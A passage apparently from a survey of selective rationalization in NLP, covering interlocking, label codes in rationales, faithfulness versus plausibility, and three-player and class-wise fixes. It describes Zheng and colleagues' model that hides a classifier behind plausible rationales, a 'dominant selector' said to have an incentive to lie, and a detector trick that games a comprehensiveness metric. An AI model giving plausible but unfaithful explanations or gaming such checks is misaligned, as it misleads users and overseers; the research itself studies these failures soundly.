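To measure this, they trained RNP to select about 20% of each review for beer appearance and compared the masks from consecutive training steps on the same reviews. After about 100 epochs, the masks differed by about 4%, which is about two selected words in a review of the maximum length, 256 words, and fewer in most reviews. Because the generator draws its masks at random, such close agreement implies that most words have a selection probability near 0 or 1, as they would if the generator were near one of the corners.

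After that, the overlap with human annotations stopped improving. Accuracy kept rising on the training reviews but not on the validation reviews, so the predictor was mostly memorizing details of a nearly fixed set of rationales. Liu, Deng and colleagues also found that the predictor's output became increasingly sensitive to small changes in its input, which they take as another sign of overfitting.

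A generator can stop exploring because it has found the best rationale, so they also tested whether better ones were available. They gave trained RNP predictors the words that people had marked in hotel reviews. In some cases, accuracy was much lower than with the model's own rationales. They conclude that the predictor misjudged the marked words, because these clearly have lower entropy than the model's rationales.

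The misjudgment is plausible, but the claim about entropy doesn't follow. If the generator encodes the label in its selection, that selection may predict the label better than any phrase a person would mark. The result is consistent with both interlocking and such a code.

### Random selections and small perturbations

Liu, Deng and colleagues tried training the predictor on all kinds of rationales, which should help if the trouble is that it sees too few, but the resulting model did not work at all. They trained the predictor for 300 epochs on random selections of 12.5% of the words in each beer review, with a new selection at every step. They then froze the predictor and trained the generator for another 300 epochs.

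They blame the failure on a lack of signal. A random selection of 12.5% of a 141-word review contains about 18 words, and only three of them are likely to come from the passage about appearance. REAL-X did well on images with random masks that keep half of the input, which for the same review would include about 13 words on appearance. The failure therefore shows that very sparse random masks are a poor training set for text, but fuller masks might still work.

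As a compromise, Liu, Deng and colleagues propose VER, which makes small random changes to the generator's own selection during training. It drops each selected word with probability p and replaces the dropped words with the same number of randomly chosen unselected ones. With 20 selected words and p = 0.3, about six words change. This trains the predictor on rationales similar to the current one, so the generator gets a fairer comparison between its current selection and a slightly better one.

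The table shows F1 with p = 0.3, averaged over five training runs. For comparison, it includes the attacker method from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* and Storek and colleagues' noise injection, which replaces some words in the rationale with words from the wider vocabulary.

| Aspect | RNP | Noise injection | Attacker | VER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 72.0 |
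| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 70.0 |
| Beer palate | 51.2 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Hotel location | 52.6 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 46.3 | 47.1 | 48.0 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 38.3 |

Liu, Deng and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 6.6%, which matches VER's lead over noise injection on palate, in F1 points. On palate, VER also leads RNP by 8.7 points and the attacker method by 4.1. Its average gain over RNP across all six aspects is 4.3 points. The evidence is strongest for appearance, where the gain of 5.5 points is well above the standard deviations of about 2. The 4.2-point gain on aroma could be chance, because RNP's results there had a standard deviation of 10.4.

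A replacement rate of 0.5 worked best for appearance and aroma, and 0.3 for the other aspects. Liu, Deng and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of marked words in the appearance and aroma reviews, which makes a random replacement more likely to be useful.

VER assumes that the best rationale is close to the current one. This is reasonable if the generator has found the right sentence but selected the wrong words in it, but doubtful if the generator is locked onto a sentence about color when the task is to judge palate. In the latter case, replacing 30% of the selected words in a typical review would add only about one word about palate. Liu, Deng and colleagues do not report testing VER from a biased start, which would be the natural way to check this.

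### Delaying the choice or starting over

Ellinson and colleagues encountered a related problem in 2026 with Hide&Seek. A strong penalty on selected features early in training could trap the model in a poor solution. They raised the penalty in proportion to the square of the training time, so it reached a quarter of its final weight halfway through training. This let the model learn to predict before it had to limit its selection, and the final loss was lower.

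Dai and Goebel describe the mutual dependence of generator and predictor as a "chicken and egg" problem that is worse for small networks. They train a small model to imitate the selection probabilities and predictions of a larger, already trained model. The small model's accuracy improved on film reviews and images. But if the larger model is locked into a poor selection, the small one will learn that selection too.

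Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, instead give each candidate generator a new predictor. Their method, GenSPP, works in rounds:

1. It starts with a population of different generators.
2. It freezes each generator and trains a predictor from scratch on that generator's selections.
3. It scores each pair on prediction and on the length and coherence of the rationales.
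4. It creates new generators by mixing the parameters of high-scoring ones and adding random noise, then repeats the process.

No predictor is already fitted to an earlier generator's selections, so a better selection gets a fair score. The loss is still concave in the policy, but a search that mixes whole sets of parameters can jump from one corner of the policy space to another without moving in small steps through the higher losses between them.

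On HateXplain, a set of social media posts with marked hate speech, GenSPP's F1 against the annotations was 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best of four other models. GenSPP scored lower than that model on classification, at 69.7 compared with 73.9. A GenSPP run took about 78 minutes instead of 4, even though Ruggeri and Signorelli had removed all posts longer than 30 tokens.

They also repeated the experiment with a code planted in the first word. The shared-encoder model's F1 on HateXplain fell from 31.2 to 7.2, while GenSPP still reached 42.8 after 150 rounds. However, the comparison favors GenSPP because the shared-encoder model had to start from the planted generator, while GenSPP's population contained only one such generator among random ones.

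Training a new predictor for each generator doesn't prevent label codes, because a new predictor can learn a code as easily as an old one. GenSPP selected nothing from posts without hate speech, so an empty rationale could signal that class. Ruggeri and Signorelli also tested it on artificial strings, designed so that a model would need all three characters of a pattern to identify the class. GenSPP scored 99.0 on classification but selected only 2.29 characters on average, so its choice of characters probably conveyed part of the label.

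## What a rationale does and does not explain

The characters that GenSPP left out of its rationales probably still influenced the predictions, because the generator processed every character before selecting which ones to pass on. This indirect influence is the main obstacle to treating a rationale as an explanation.

### The argument from exclusion

The case for select-then-predict models has three steps:

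1. The predictor receives only the rationale.
2. Words that the predictor doesn't receive can't affect its output.
3. The rationale therefore explains the prediction.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) set out this argument in full in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information the model actually used, and they want such explanations partly to find out whether a classifier exploits sensitive features such as gender. Their model, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on whole texts. A scoring method then rates how much each word mattered to that classifier, and the program keeps the words or the passage with the highest scores. Finally, a new predictor learns to label texts from those words alone. The scores may not reflect how the first classifier worked, but the new predictor still receives only the selected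 words.

The restriction can reduce accuracy only slightly. On long film reviews, FRESH scored 94% with 30% of the words, compared with 95% for a model given the full text. The drop was larger on single sentences from reviews, where FRESH scored 81% with 20% of the words, compared with 90% for the full-text model.

Researchers still argue that the select-then-predict design can make rationales faithful. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits the design with "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification", and Liu, Deng and colleagues wrote the same year that extracting the rationale first can ensure its faithfulness to the prediction.

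The first two steps are correct, and they give these models an advantage over attention. The third step doesn't follow, because two networks produce the prediction and the restriction applies to only one of them.

### When an unselected word matters

With g for the generator and f for the predictor, the whole model is

ŷ = f(M ⊙ X), where M = g(X)

The generator reads the whole text X to choose the mask M, and the predictor then reads only the selected words. Editing an unselected word and rerunning the generator may therefore change the mask, and with it the prediction. Someone who asks whether a word mattered usually wants to know what the model would have predicted without it, and finding out requires rerunning the generator.

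Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical model that scores film reviews from 0 to 1:

| The review contains | Rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" without either word | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0.5 |

The word "good" affects the score in the first three rows but appears in only one of the rationales. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. To rule it out, they run the generator a second time on its own rationale. Given only "very", this model selects nothing, and the score falls from 1 to 0.5. They prove that a text contains no handshake if the second run returns the same words as the first.

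If the generator selects the same words again when given only its rationale, deleting all the unselected words together leaves the prediction unchanged. But a rationale can still pass this check when it is only a code for the prediction. Suppose a generator selects a comma if it finds praise and a full stop otherwise. From a negative review it selects a full stop. Given only that full stop, it again finds no praise and selects the full stop, so the meaningless rationale passes. Failing the check is not conclusive either, since the generator may just have dropped a word like "the" the second time.

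Camburu and colleagues needed the check because they wanted to test post-hoc explanations using Lei and colleagues' model, and that test requires knowing which words are irrelevant. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same plan and warns that a model of this type "may not always faithfully explain itself".

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't explain why FRESH selected a particular rationale or how the predictor used it. For example, if a rationale contains no gendered words, the predictor didn't read any, but the generator may still have chosen different words for men and women. To exclude gender from the decision, a developer would have to hide it from the generator too.

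### A film about Iran

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "dominant selector", a generator that decides the label itself and then selects words that lead the predictor to the same label. In their invented example, a reviewer of an interesting film about the history of Iran is "only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly labels the review negative, with "disappointed" as the rationale.

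In this example, "Iran" predicts a negative label better than "disappointed" does, because many positive reviews contain phrases such as "not disappointed". The developers also trained the generator to imitate rationales marked by people, who would avoid giving a country as the reason for a bad review. The generator can imitate those rationales and still base the label on the country by selecting "disappointed" when it detects "Iran". If the film were about Hawaii, the model would label the review positive.

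The predictor can learn to rely on a word because of when the generator selects it. Suppose that 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but 90% of those that also mention Iran are. If the generator selects "disappointed" only when the review mentions Iran, the predictor learns that a review is 90% likely to be negative when it receives "disappointed". The increase from 60% to 90% comes entirely from the mention of Iran, which the predictor never receives.

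Jacovi and Goldberg write that such a model has an incentive to lie, but the two training objectives explain the behavior without assuming any intention to deceive. The example depends on the objective based on human rationales. RNP trains without marked words, so its training would not favor selecting "disappointed" over "Iran", and selecting "Iran" would expose the bias.

They judge explanations by three uses. A person may want to dispute a decision, a developer may want to debug the model, and someone who doesn't know the right answer may want advice. The rationale "disappointed" misleads all three:

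- The review's author might object that wanting a longer film is a compliment, but would have no reason to object to the role of "Iran".
- A developer needs to know whether the generator selected the wrong words or the predictor misread the right ones. Here the selected word looks relevant, so the developer would probably blame the predictor and add positive reviews containing "disappointed" to the training data. The generator would still be reacting to "Iran".
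- A person seeking advice would see an ordinary reason for a negative label and might trust the model more because of it.

### A classifier hidden in the generator

The Iran example depends on a particular bias in the data. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, give a construction that works with any classifier:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts.
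2. Select the first word of a text if that classifier's prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's prediction from the selected words.

The predictor only has to count words, so the model is as accurate as the hidden classifier. This version is easy to spot because the rationales make no sense, so Zheng and colleagues disguise it. The generator now selects the three most positive words in the text, judged by similarity to a list of positive words, if the hidden classifier's prediction is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative. A single network can then learn to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, so the model looks like an ordinary generator and predictor.

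A review might praise the acting and criticize the plot. If the hidden classifier labels it negative because of the director's name, the generator could still select "dull", "clumsy" and "tedious". All three words are real criticism and support the label, but the classifier did not use them to choose it.

If the reviewer complains that the model ignored the praise, the rationale can't show whether it did, because the hidden classifier may have processed the praise and given it little weight. A developer who examines the predictor will find that it handles the selected words correctly, because the errors come from the hidden classifier. The rationale also can't help anyone decide whether to trust the prediction, since it fits the label whether the label is right or wrong.

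The construction proves that a model can have sensible rationales and high accuracy even when its decision is hidden. Zheng and colleagues say a flexible generator could learn such a procedure by itself, but they don't show that one has.

FRESH has nearly the same structure, because its selection also depends on a classifier that reads the whole text. FRESH doesn't select words in order to signal a label, so its rationales are less likely to contain a code, but a black box still determines which words a person sees.

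Zheng and colleagues compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image classifier passes to its last layer. Those numbers are the last layer's only input, but researchers rarely treat them as an explanation because they don't understand how the earlier layers produced them. The comparison is a little unfair to rationales, since a person can read the selected words and reject a comma or a dash as an explanation, which isn't possible with a list of internal numbers.

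### Features that decide which features count

A rationale can also contain only relevant words and still omit the most important one. Jethani and colleagues call a feature a control-flow feature if its only role is to determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury, in predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If the troponin level is abnormal, images of the heart best predict the patient's risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative.

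Their Lemma 2 covers data generated by a decision tree, in which control-flow features determine the branch and each branch uses a different set of features to determine the probability of the label. If the penalty rises with every selected feature, the preferred solution for a jointly trained generator and predictor omits the control-flow features. For example, when troponin level is the control-flow feature, the generator uses it to select either the heart images or the X-ray. The predictor can identify the branch from the type of image, so selecting troponin as well would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

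Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets like those Ellinson and colleagues later used. In these datasets, the sign of the eleventh number determines which of two groups of numbers matters. The table shows how often each method selected the eleventh number, followed by the method's accuracy on the three datasets.

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
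| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% | 67.1%, 70.5%, 76.7% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% | 71.3%, 71.4%, 80.6% |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 24.5% | 27.2% | 71.0%, 71.2%, 80.6% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70.1%, 71.5%, 79.6% |

INVASE and BASE-X omitted the deciding number in more than half of the examples but were still about as accurate as REAL-X, which always included it, so their accuracy did not reveal the omissions.

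According to the lemma, the jointly trained methods should never select the eleventh number. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete optimization. L2X has no penalty on the number of features, only a fixed limit, so it can include the eleventh number when there is room, and its rates are consistent with this. On the first two datasets the limit was four, and one of the two groups contained only two numbers, which left room in half of the examples. On the third dataset both groups had four numbers and the limit was five, so there was always room for one more.

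The omission is serious for a patient whose troponin test was faulty. The explanation shows a chest X-ray, so the patient has no reason to dispute the blood test that led the model to use it. A developer may notice that the model used the wrong kind of image but won't see why. A doctor seeking advice learns what the X-ray contributed, but not that it would have been the wrong evidence if the troponin level had been abnormal.

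A milder example comes from beer reviews, where a generator trained on aroma can use the one-letter heading "s" to find the right passage and then leave the heading out of the rationale. The selected words may be good evidence, but a reader who sees only "stale cereal grains" can't tell whether they describe the smell or the taste.

The lemma requires each branch to use a different set of features, so it doesn't cover a review in which the reviewer praises a film and admits at the end that the praise was a joke. The same words of praise would support opposite labels depending on whether the admission is there, so the predictor would need either the admission or a code for it.

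### Can people anticipate the selection?

These three cases are artificial. In ordinary models nobody knows the generator's true reasons, so Zheng and colleagues ran a weaker test of whether its selections follow a pattern that people can understand. They trained two models, one following Lei and colleagues' design and the other Bastings and colleagues', to sort single-sentence film reviews into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The models selected 23.1% and 24.9% of the words and were 43.3% and 47.3% accurate, respectively.

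A program then replaced one noun, verb or adjective in a sentence, for example "story" with "narrative". BERT generated 30 words that fit the sentence, and the program used the highest-ranked one that a dictionary database listed as a synonym. Five graduate students checked 100 replacements. They judged that 91 preserved the sentiment and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91.

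Zheng and colleagues counted only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings and colleagues' design and 22.6% for Lei and colleagues'. Usually the model added one word to the rationale or dropped one from it.

The position of the changes matters more than these totals. In Lei and colleagues' design, 78.3% of the changes affected the replaced word itself, which is little cause for concern. In Bastings and colleagues' design, only 29.6% did, and other changes often occurred five or more words away. Given the totals, that is roughly 5 changes elsewhere in the sentence per 100 replacements for the first design and 30 for the second. The 30 may overstate the problem, because that model gives each word a value between 0 and 1 and Zheng and colleagues counted any value above 0 as selected, so a move from 0 to 0.01 counted as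 a change.

In a test of people's understanding, graduate students with knowledge of machine learning saw ten examples of rationales before and after a replacement. They then picked the model's real rationales from two options in each of 20 questions. They were right in 45 of 80 answers, or 56%. Guessing would give 40 on average, and would often give 45 or more. The sample is also too small to rule out some understanding, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 67%. Ten examples may have been too few to learn from.

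The results show that the selections are hard to anticipate, not that they contain a code. Even without a code, a word whose selection probability is near the threshold may enter or leave the rationale after any small edit. But if even people with relevant training can't anticipate the selection, they are unlikely to notice when it depends on something it shouldn't.

### Why a convincing rationale can be worse

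People can easily tell whether a rationale looks reasonable, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Its example is a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

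Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, since judging that requires understanding the model, and anyone who already did wouldn't need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

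Jain and colleagues tested plausibility by asking people to label 100 texts per task from the rationales alone. Three people judged each rationale, and the majority decided the label. The table shows how often the majority was right. All the rationales in it are continuous passages except the human ones, which are whatever the annotators had marked.

| Source of the rationale | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
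|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH | 92% | 69% |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 88% | 57% |
| Random passage | 84% | 65% |

People labeled film reviews almost as well from a random passage as from one selected by Lei and colleagues' model, probably because 30% of a long review usually reveals the verdict. They rated the model's passages as easier to read than the human rationales, at 4.17 against 3.82 out of 5. On reading comprehension, the same model's passages were less useful than random ones. A rationale can therefore read well and support the right label even if its selection was arbitrary. Jain and colleagues conclude that plausibility and faithfulness can occur together but don't necessarily do so.

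Researchers compare these models by their F1 scores against human annotations, but these scores also measure plausibility. A low score can reveal a problem, as it did for the planted codes, but a high score is weaker evidence because Zheng and colleagues' disguised model would probably mark many of the words that people mark.

A user who sees a lone comma as the rationale can tell that something is wrong. Training the generator to produce convincing rationales, such as "disappointed", can remove that warning without fixing the underlying problem. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem. In their view, users need to understand how a model reached its decision so that they can judge for themselves whether the process was reasonable.

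To describe these failures, they require an explanation to be aligned as well as faithful. An explanation is aligned if the model's actual process matches the process people infer from the explanation. People may take a rationale for a summary, selected before a label is chosen, or for evidence, selected afterwards to support the choice. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither, because its generator may already have chosen a label, while its predictor still has to choose one from the selected words. By their account, the comma is a faithful rationale because the predictor used it and nothing else, but it is not an aligned one.

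Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and propose measuring how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or type of input. Researchers haven't settled on a measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

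### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to reverse the order, in a design they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. A selector chooses words that should lead to the same label.
3. The predictor labels those words alone, to verify that they do.

The selector can't influence the decision, because the predictor has already made it. The design also avoids the accuracy lost by predicting from only a few words. In Jain and colleagues' film-review experiment, Lei and colleagues' model scored 87%, while the full-text model scored 95%. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a 160% increase in error, from 5% to 13%.

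But the predictor now reads the whole text, so the design no longer guarantees that unselected words had no effect. For the review of the film about Iran, the predictor could choose a negative label because of "Iran", and the selector could still choose "disappointed". If "disappointed" alone also produces a negative label, it passes verification. The user sees the same word as before, but can now conclude only that it supports the decision, not that it caused it.

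Many selections can pass verification, so Jacovi and Goldberg let the user ask why the model predicted its label rather than a particular alternative. The user marks words that seem to support the alternative. If the predictor outputs the alternative from those words alone, the program searches for the shortest addition that restores the original label.

They tried an automatic version on a news article about a software flaw in Siemens phones that might hurt the company's earnings. The predictor had classified it as science and technology instead of business. Given the article without its title, the predictor chose business. Adding back any one of the title words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the error. This is more useful for debugging than a list of supporting words because it locates the part of the text that led to the mistake. In the Iran example, the same search might reveal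 the role of "Iran" if it lists every word that restores the negative label and doesn't stop at "disappointed".

Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the predictor on texts with most words hidden. If the predictor learned only from complete texts, its output for these fragments may be arbitrary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this matters. Suppose a network learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and someone then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The task's training data did not include that symbol, so the network's output depends largely on its starting weights and other training settings. An explanation based on this output reflects those settings more than anything the network learned about sentiment.

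As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of every text to the training data, with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words left visible. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets and made the models much more robust to hidden words. They don't claim that it completely removes the influence of the starting weights. EVAL-X also trains on random masks, but it is a separate judge. Hase and colleagues train the classifier itself, so the test applies to the model that makes the decisions.

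Jacovi and Goldberg had taken a similar precaution by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training, so the objection is weaker against their implementation than against the general idea. Even with good training, their verification has another weakness, because it requires only that the rationale and the full text get the same label, even if their probabilities differ widely. If a predictor gives a lone comma a 51% chance of being positive, the comma passes verification for every positive review that contains one. The sufficiency condition, which requires roughly the same probability as for the full text, would exclude the comma whenever the predictor was confident about the full text.

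### Selecting first, but understandably

Zheng and colleagues want to keep selection before prediction. In their view, the generator should collect evidence for every class without bias, and the predictor should weigh that evidence. People can trust this arrangement only if they understand how the generator selects words. The predictor may remain a black box, but if the generator is one too, Zheng and colleagues think people cannot interpret any part of the model.

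Jacovi and Goldberg partly agree. They accept that select-then-predict could provide real summaries if the generator had no access to the task, but they knew of no model with this property. For some beer reviews, a rule that selects everything between the heading for smell and the next heading would come close. Anyone could follow it, and it couldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the beer. But it would fail on every review without headings, and it would select more words than a trained generator does. Neural generators are popular because they can find the relevant passage without such rules, but this flexibility also makes their selections hard to explain.

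Predict-select-verify suits a user who wants supporting evidence for a decision based on the full text. If the user instead needs to know that certain words had no influence, the model has to select before it predicts, and the generator's choice can't depend on those words either.

### Explaining the data instead of the model

Selective rationalization is best defended as a way to explain data rather than models. Liu, Deng and colleagues and Liu, Niu and colleagues both describe the method as "data-centric", meaning that it should explain the connection between a text and its true label, not the output of a particular model. The generator is then a search tool, and "stale cereal grains" is a good rationale if it really is evidence of a bad aroma, whatever led the generator to select it.

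This defense answers much of Zheng and colleagues' critique. Their disguised model selects real praise and criticism, which a researcher studying reviews could use whatever the hidden classifier did. But these selections don't help someone who wants to dispute a decision, because that person needs to know why this model reached it.

Liu, Niu and colleagues accept that earlier research considers a rationale faithful to the model's prediction, and ask whether it is also faithful to the dataset. Meaningless rationales fail this standard. For example, a comma that is equally common in positive and negative reviews is not faithful to the dataset, even if the predictor responds to it reliably.

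The same standard applies when the extracted rationales are used to train other models, which both papers suggest as a way to keep those models from learning from irrelevant or harmful text. If the rationales contain a code, the new model can learn the code instead of the task, as a judge trained on them would. It can then do badly on ordinary reviews.

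## Checking the text that was left out

If the rationale is a single comma, every informative word is still in the rest of the review. A second classifier that reads only the unselected words could then predict the label well, which would show that the rationale had left out the evidence. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues build this check into training.

### Comprehensiveness

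They call a rationale comprehensive if the complement leaves clearly more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does:

H(Y|Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y|Z) + h

Here Zᶜ is the complement, (1 − M) ⊙ X, and the constant h sets the required gap.

In the example of the thousand reviews, the comma code leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. Removing one comma doesn't change how the rest of the review describes the beer. If every review supports odds of 90 to 10, the complement also leaves 0.47 bits, so the code fails the condition for any positive h. If the rationale contained all the evidence, the complement would leave 1 bit, and the gap would be 0.53 bits, the largest possible here.

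The complement can also reveal the generator's code, because removing the selected words leaves gaps. If the generator selects the first word for one class and the last word for the other, the position of the gap identifies the class.

Comprehensiveness also helps make rationales complete. *Breaking Free from MMI* describes a test of a trained RNP predictor on annotated rationales in which some words were replaced with random words from the same text. Once more than 60% of the annotated words were present, adding the others improved the predictions only slowly. Prediction loss therefore does little to make a generator select the last informative words. A check on the complement adds pressure to select them, because they may be enough on their own to predict the label.

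The ERASER benchmark, a set of tests for explanations, uses "comprehensiveness" for a different measure, the drop in a classifier's confidence when someone deletes the explanation from the text. Hsia and colleagues raised this score from 0.18 to 0.89 on film reviews without changing the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. They added a detector that recognized texts with deleted words and then set the confidence close to zero. With the detector, even random explanations scored 0.65, while the best ordinary method scored 0.38. This trick doesn't work against Yu, Chang and colleagues' condition, which concerns how well any classifier could predict the label from the text left out.

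### The three-player game

Their model adds a third network, the complement predictor, to the generator and predictor. Write L for the predictor's cross-entropy and Lᶜ for the complement predictor's. Each predictor minimizes its own cross-entropy, while the generator minimizes

L + λ max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0) + penalties for length and breaks

The middle term, the margin loss, is zero when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h. With h at 0.3 bits, the comma code has a margin loss of 0.47 − 0.47 + 0.3 = 0.3. A phrase that contains all the evidence has a margin loss of zero, because 0.47 − 1 + 0.3 is negative. The penalties for length and breaks are also zero up to a set limit, so if the length limit is eight words, a comma has no advantage over an eight-word phrase.

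Yu, Chang and colleagues prove that a selection rule is a global optimum of this objective if it is sufficient, comprehensive and compact. The proof assumes that both predictors are flexible enough to reach the lowest possible cross-entropy. Each condition then minimizes one part of the objective. If a rule that meets all three conditions exists, any other global optimum must meet them too, so the comma code cannot be a global optimum.

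But such a rule may not exist. If a reviewer repeats the verdict in five sentences, no eight-word selection can remove it from the unselected text. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the optimum, and the three networks can still converge to a poor solution.

### A generator that receives the predicted label

Yu, Chang and colleagues call a generator "introspective" if it receives a full-text classifier's prediction along with the text. They introduced this design because a generator that can't identify the label may select misleading words and make the predictor less accurate.

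The introspective generator can learn a code more easily than RNP's generator because it receives the class as an input and only needs a different signal for each value. RNP's generator has to learn to recognize the class from the predictor's feedback. Without a third player, the introspective model selected ". looks" and two instances of "no" from a review that calls a cloudy beer "pretty gross". With the third player, it selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

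### Results with the third player

Yu, Chang and colleagues measured how much the complement, the text a model leaves out, reveals about the label. They used beer reviews cut down to the passage about appearance. The models selected an average of eight words per passage. A classifier given the full passage was 87.1% accurate.

| Model | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the complement |
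|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| RNP | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| RNP with third player | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective with third player | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The introspective model's rationales were almost as predictive as the full passage, but so were the words it left out. Those words were even more predictive than the words left out by a random selection. Either the rationales contained less evidence than random words, or the gaps where they had been removed revealed the label. Both explanations would be consistent with the rationales acting as a code for the label.

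When the generator was given a label, adding the third player reduced the complement's accuracy from 85.8% to 73.6%. Adding it to RNP reduced that accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the third player mainly repaired the damage done by giving the generator a label. The complement remained far more predictive than chance, so these rationales still left out useful words.

The comparison may also favor the three-player models. For the models without a third player, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the complement, and this classifier had no influence on the generator. For the three-player models, the score came from the complement predictor that the generator had trained against. A new classifier might have found more information in the words these models left out.

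On full reviews with 10% of the words selected, the third player raised the introspective model's precision from 68.4% to 85.7%, about the same as RNP's 86.1%. The introspective model's accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.2%, but remained four points above RNP's. The method should help most with completeness, which recall measures directly. With 20% of the words selected, the third player raised recall from 80.0% to 85.2% for RNP and from 59.6% to 79.4% for the introspective model.

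#### Can people read the complement?

Two evaluators, neither of them an author, read appearance passages in which asterisks replaced the rationale. They guessed whether each review was positive or negative, then said whether the remaining words were enough to tell. The passages appeared in random order and came from RNP and from the introspective model with the third player.

The evaluators found the left-out text insufficient in 43.5% of cases for RNP and 54.0% for the three-player model, a statistically significant difference. Their guesses were right 63.5% and 58.0% of the time, respectively. This evidence is useful because the generator had not trained against these evaluators, but the effect is small, and people still did better than chance using the text that either model left out.

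The judgments were also not very consistent. On 50 examples that both evaluators judged, they agreed 76% of the time about whether the text was sufficient. They would have agreed about 50% of the time if each had answered "insufficient" at random for about half the examples, so the kappa is only about 0.5. The test also changed both the generator's access to a label and whether there was a third player, so we can't tell which change helped.

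#### Other tasks and later tests

The method did less well on AskUbuntu, a collection of questions from users of the Ubuntu operating system. The task is to find questions similar to a given one, and the score measures how highly the model ranks them. The model scored 51.6 with the full question, 43.6 with RNP's rationales and 47.8 with their complements. Adding the third player to RNP raised the rationale score to 48.6 and lowered the complement score to 46.1. With the introspective model, however, the two scores were almost equal after the third player was added, at 48.6 and 48.4. Yu, Chang and colleagues suggest that the questions contain too many informative words to fit in a short rationale.

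Later tests found little or no benefit on beer reviews. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, some of the same researchers found that the three-player model had a lower F1 than RNP for appearance (68.2 against 72.8) and about the same F1 for aroma (66.7 against 65.9) and palate (50.3 against 51.0). *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (2021) reports much lower F1 scores for the three-player model, at 9.5, 32.6 and 10.7. Its precision for appearance was 15.8%, no better than random selection. The choice of reviews may explain part of this, since RNP also did very badly when Chang and colleagues trained it on highly correlated ratings.

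### Selecting evidence for both classes

Chang and colleagues take a different approach in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. Their method, CAR, selects evidence for each class, including the wrong one. For the negative class, it trains three parts:

- a factual generator, which selects words from negative reviews;
- a counterfactual generator, which selects words from positive reviews;
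- a discriminator, which receives a selection and estimates the probability that it came from the factual generator.

Both generators train to raise that probability, while the discriminator trains to tell their selections apart. Three more parts do the same for the positive class. In practice, one network per class performs both generator roles, and the true label it receives during training determines which role applies. The label is unknown for new reviews, so the program runs each network in its factual role.

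A punctuation code doesn't help the factual generator in this game because the counterfactual generator can copy it. Suppose the factual generator selects a comma from every negative review, and every positive review also contains a comma. The counterfactual generator can then select a comma too, so the discriminator can't distinguish the selections and outputs 50%.

A word like "stale" is harder for the counterfactual generator to copy. Suppose it occurs in 40% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. The factual generator can select it in up to 40% of its reviews, but the counterfactual generator in at most 5%. If the classes are balanced, the discriminator can assign a probability of 40/(40 + 5), or 89%, that a selected "stale" came from a negative review.

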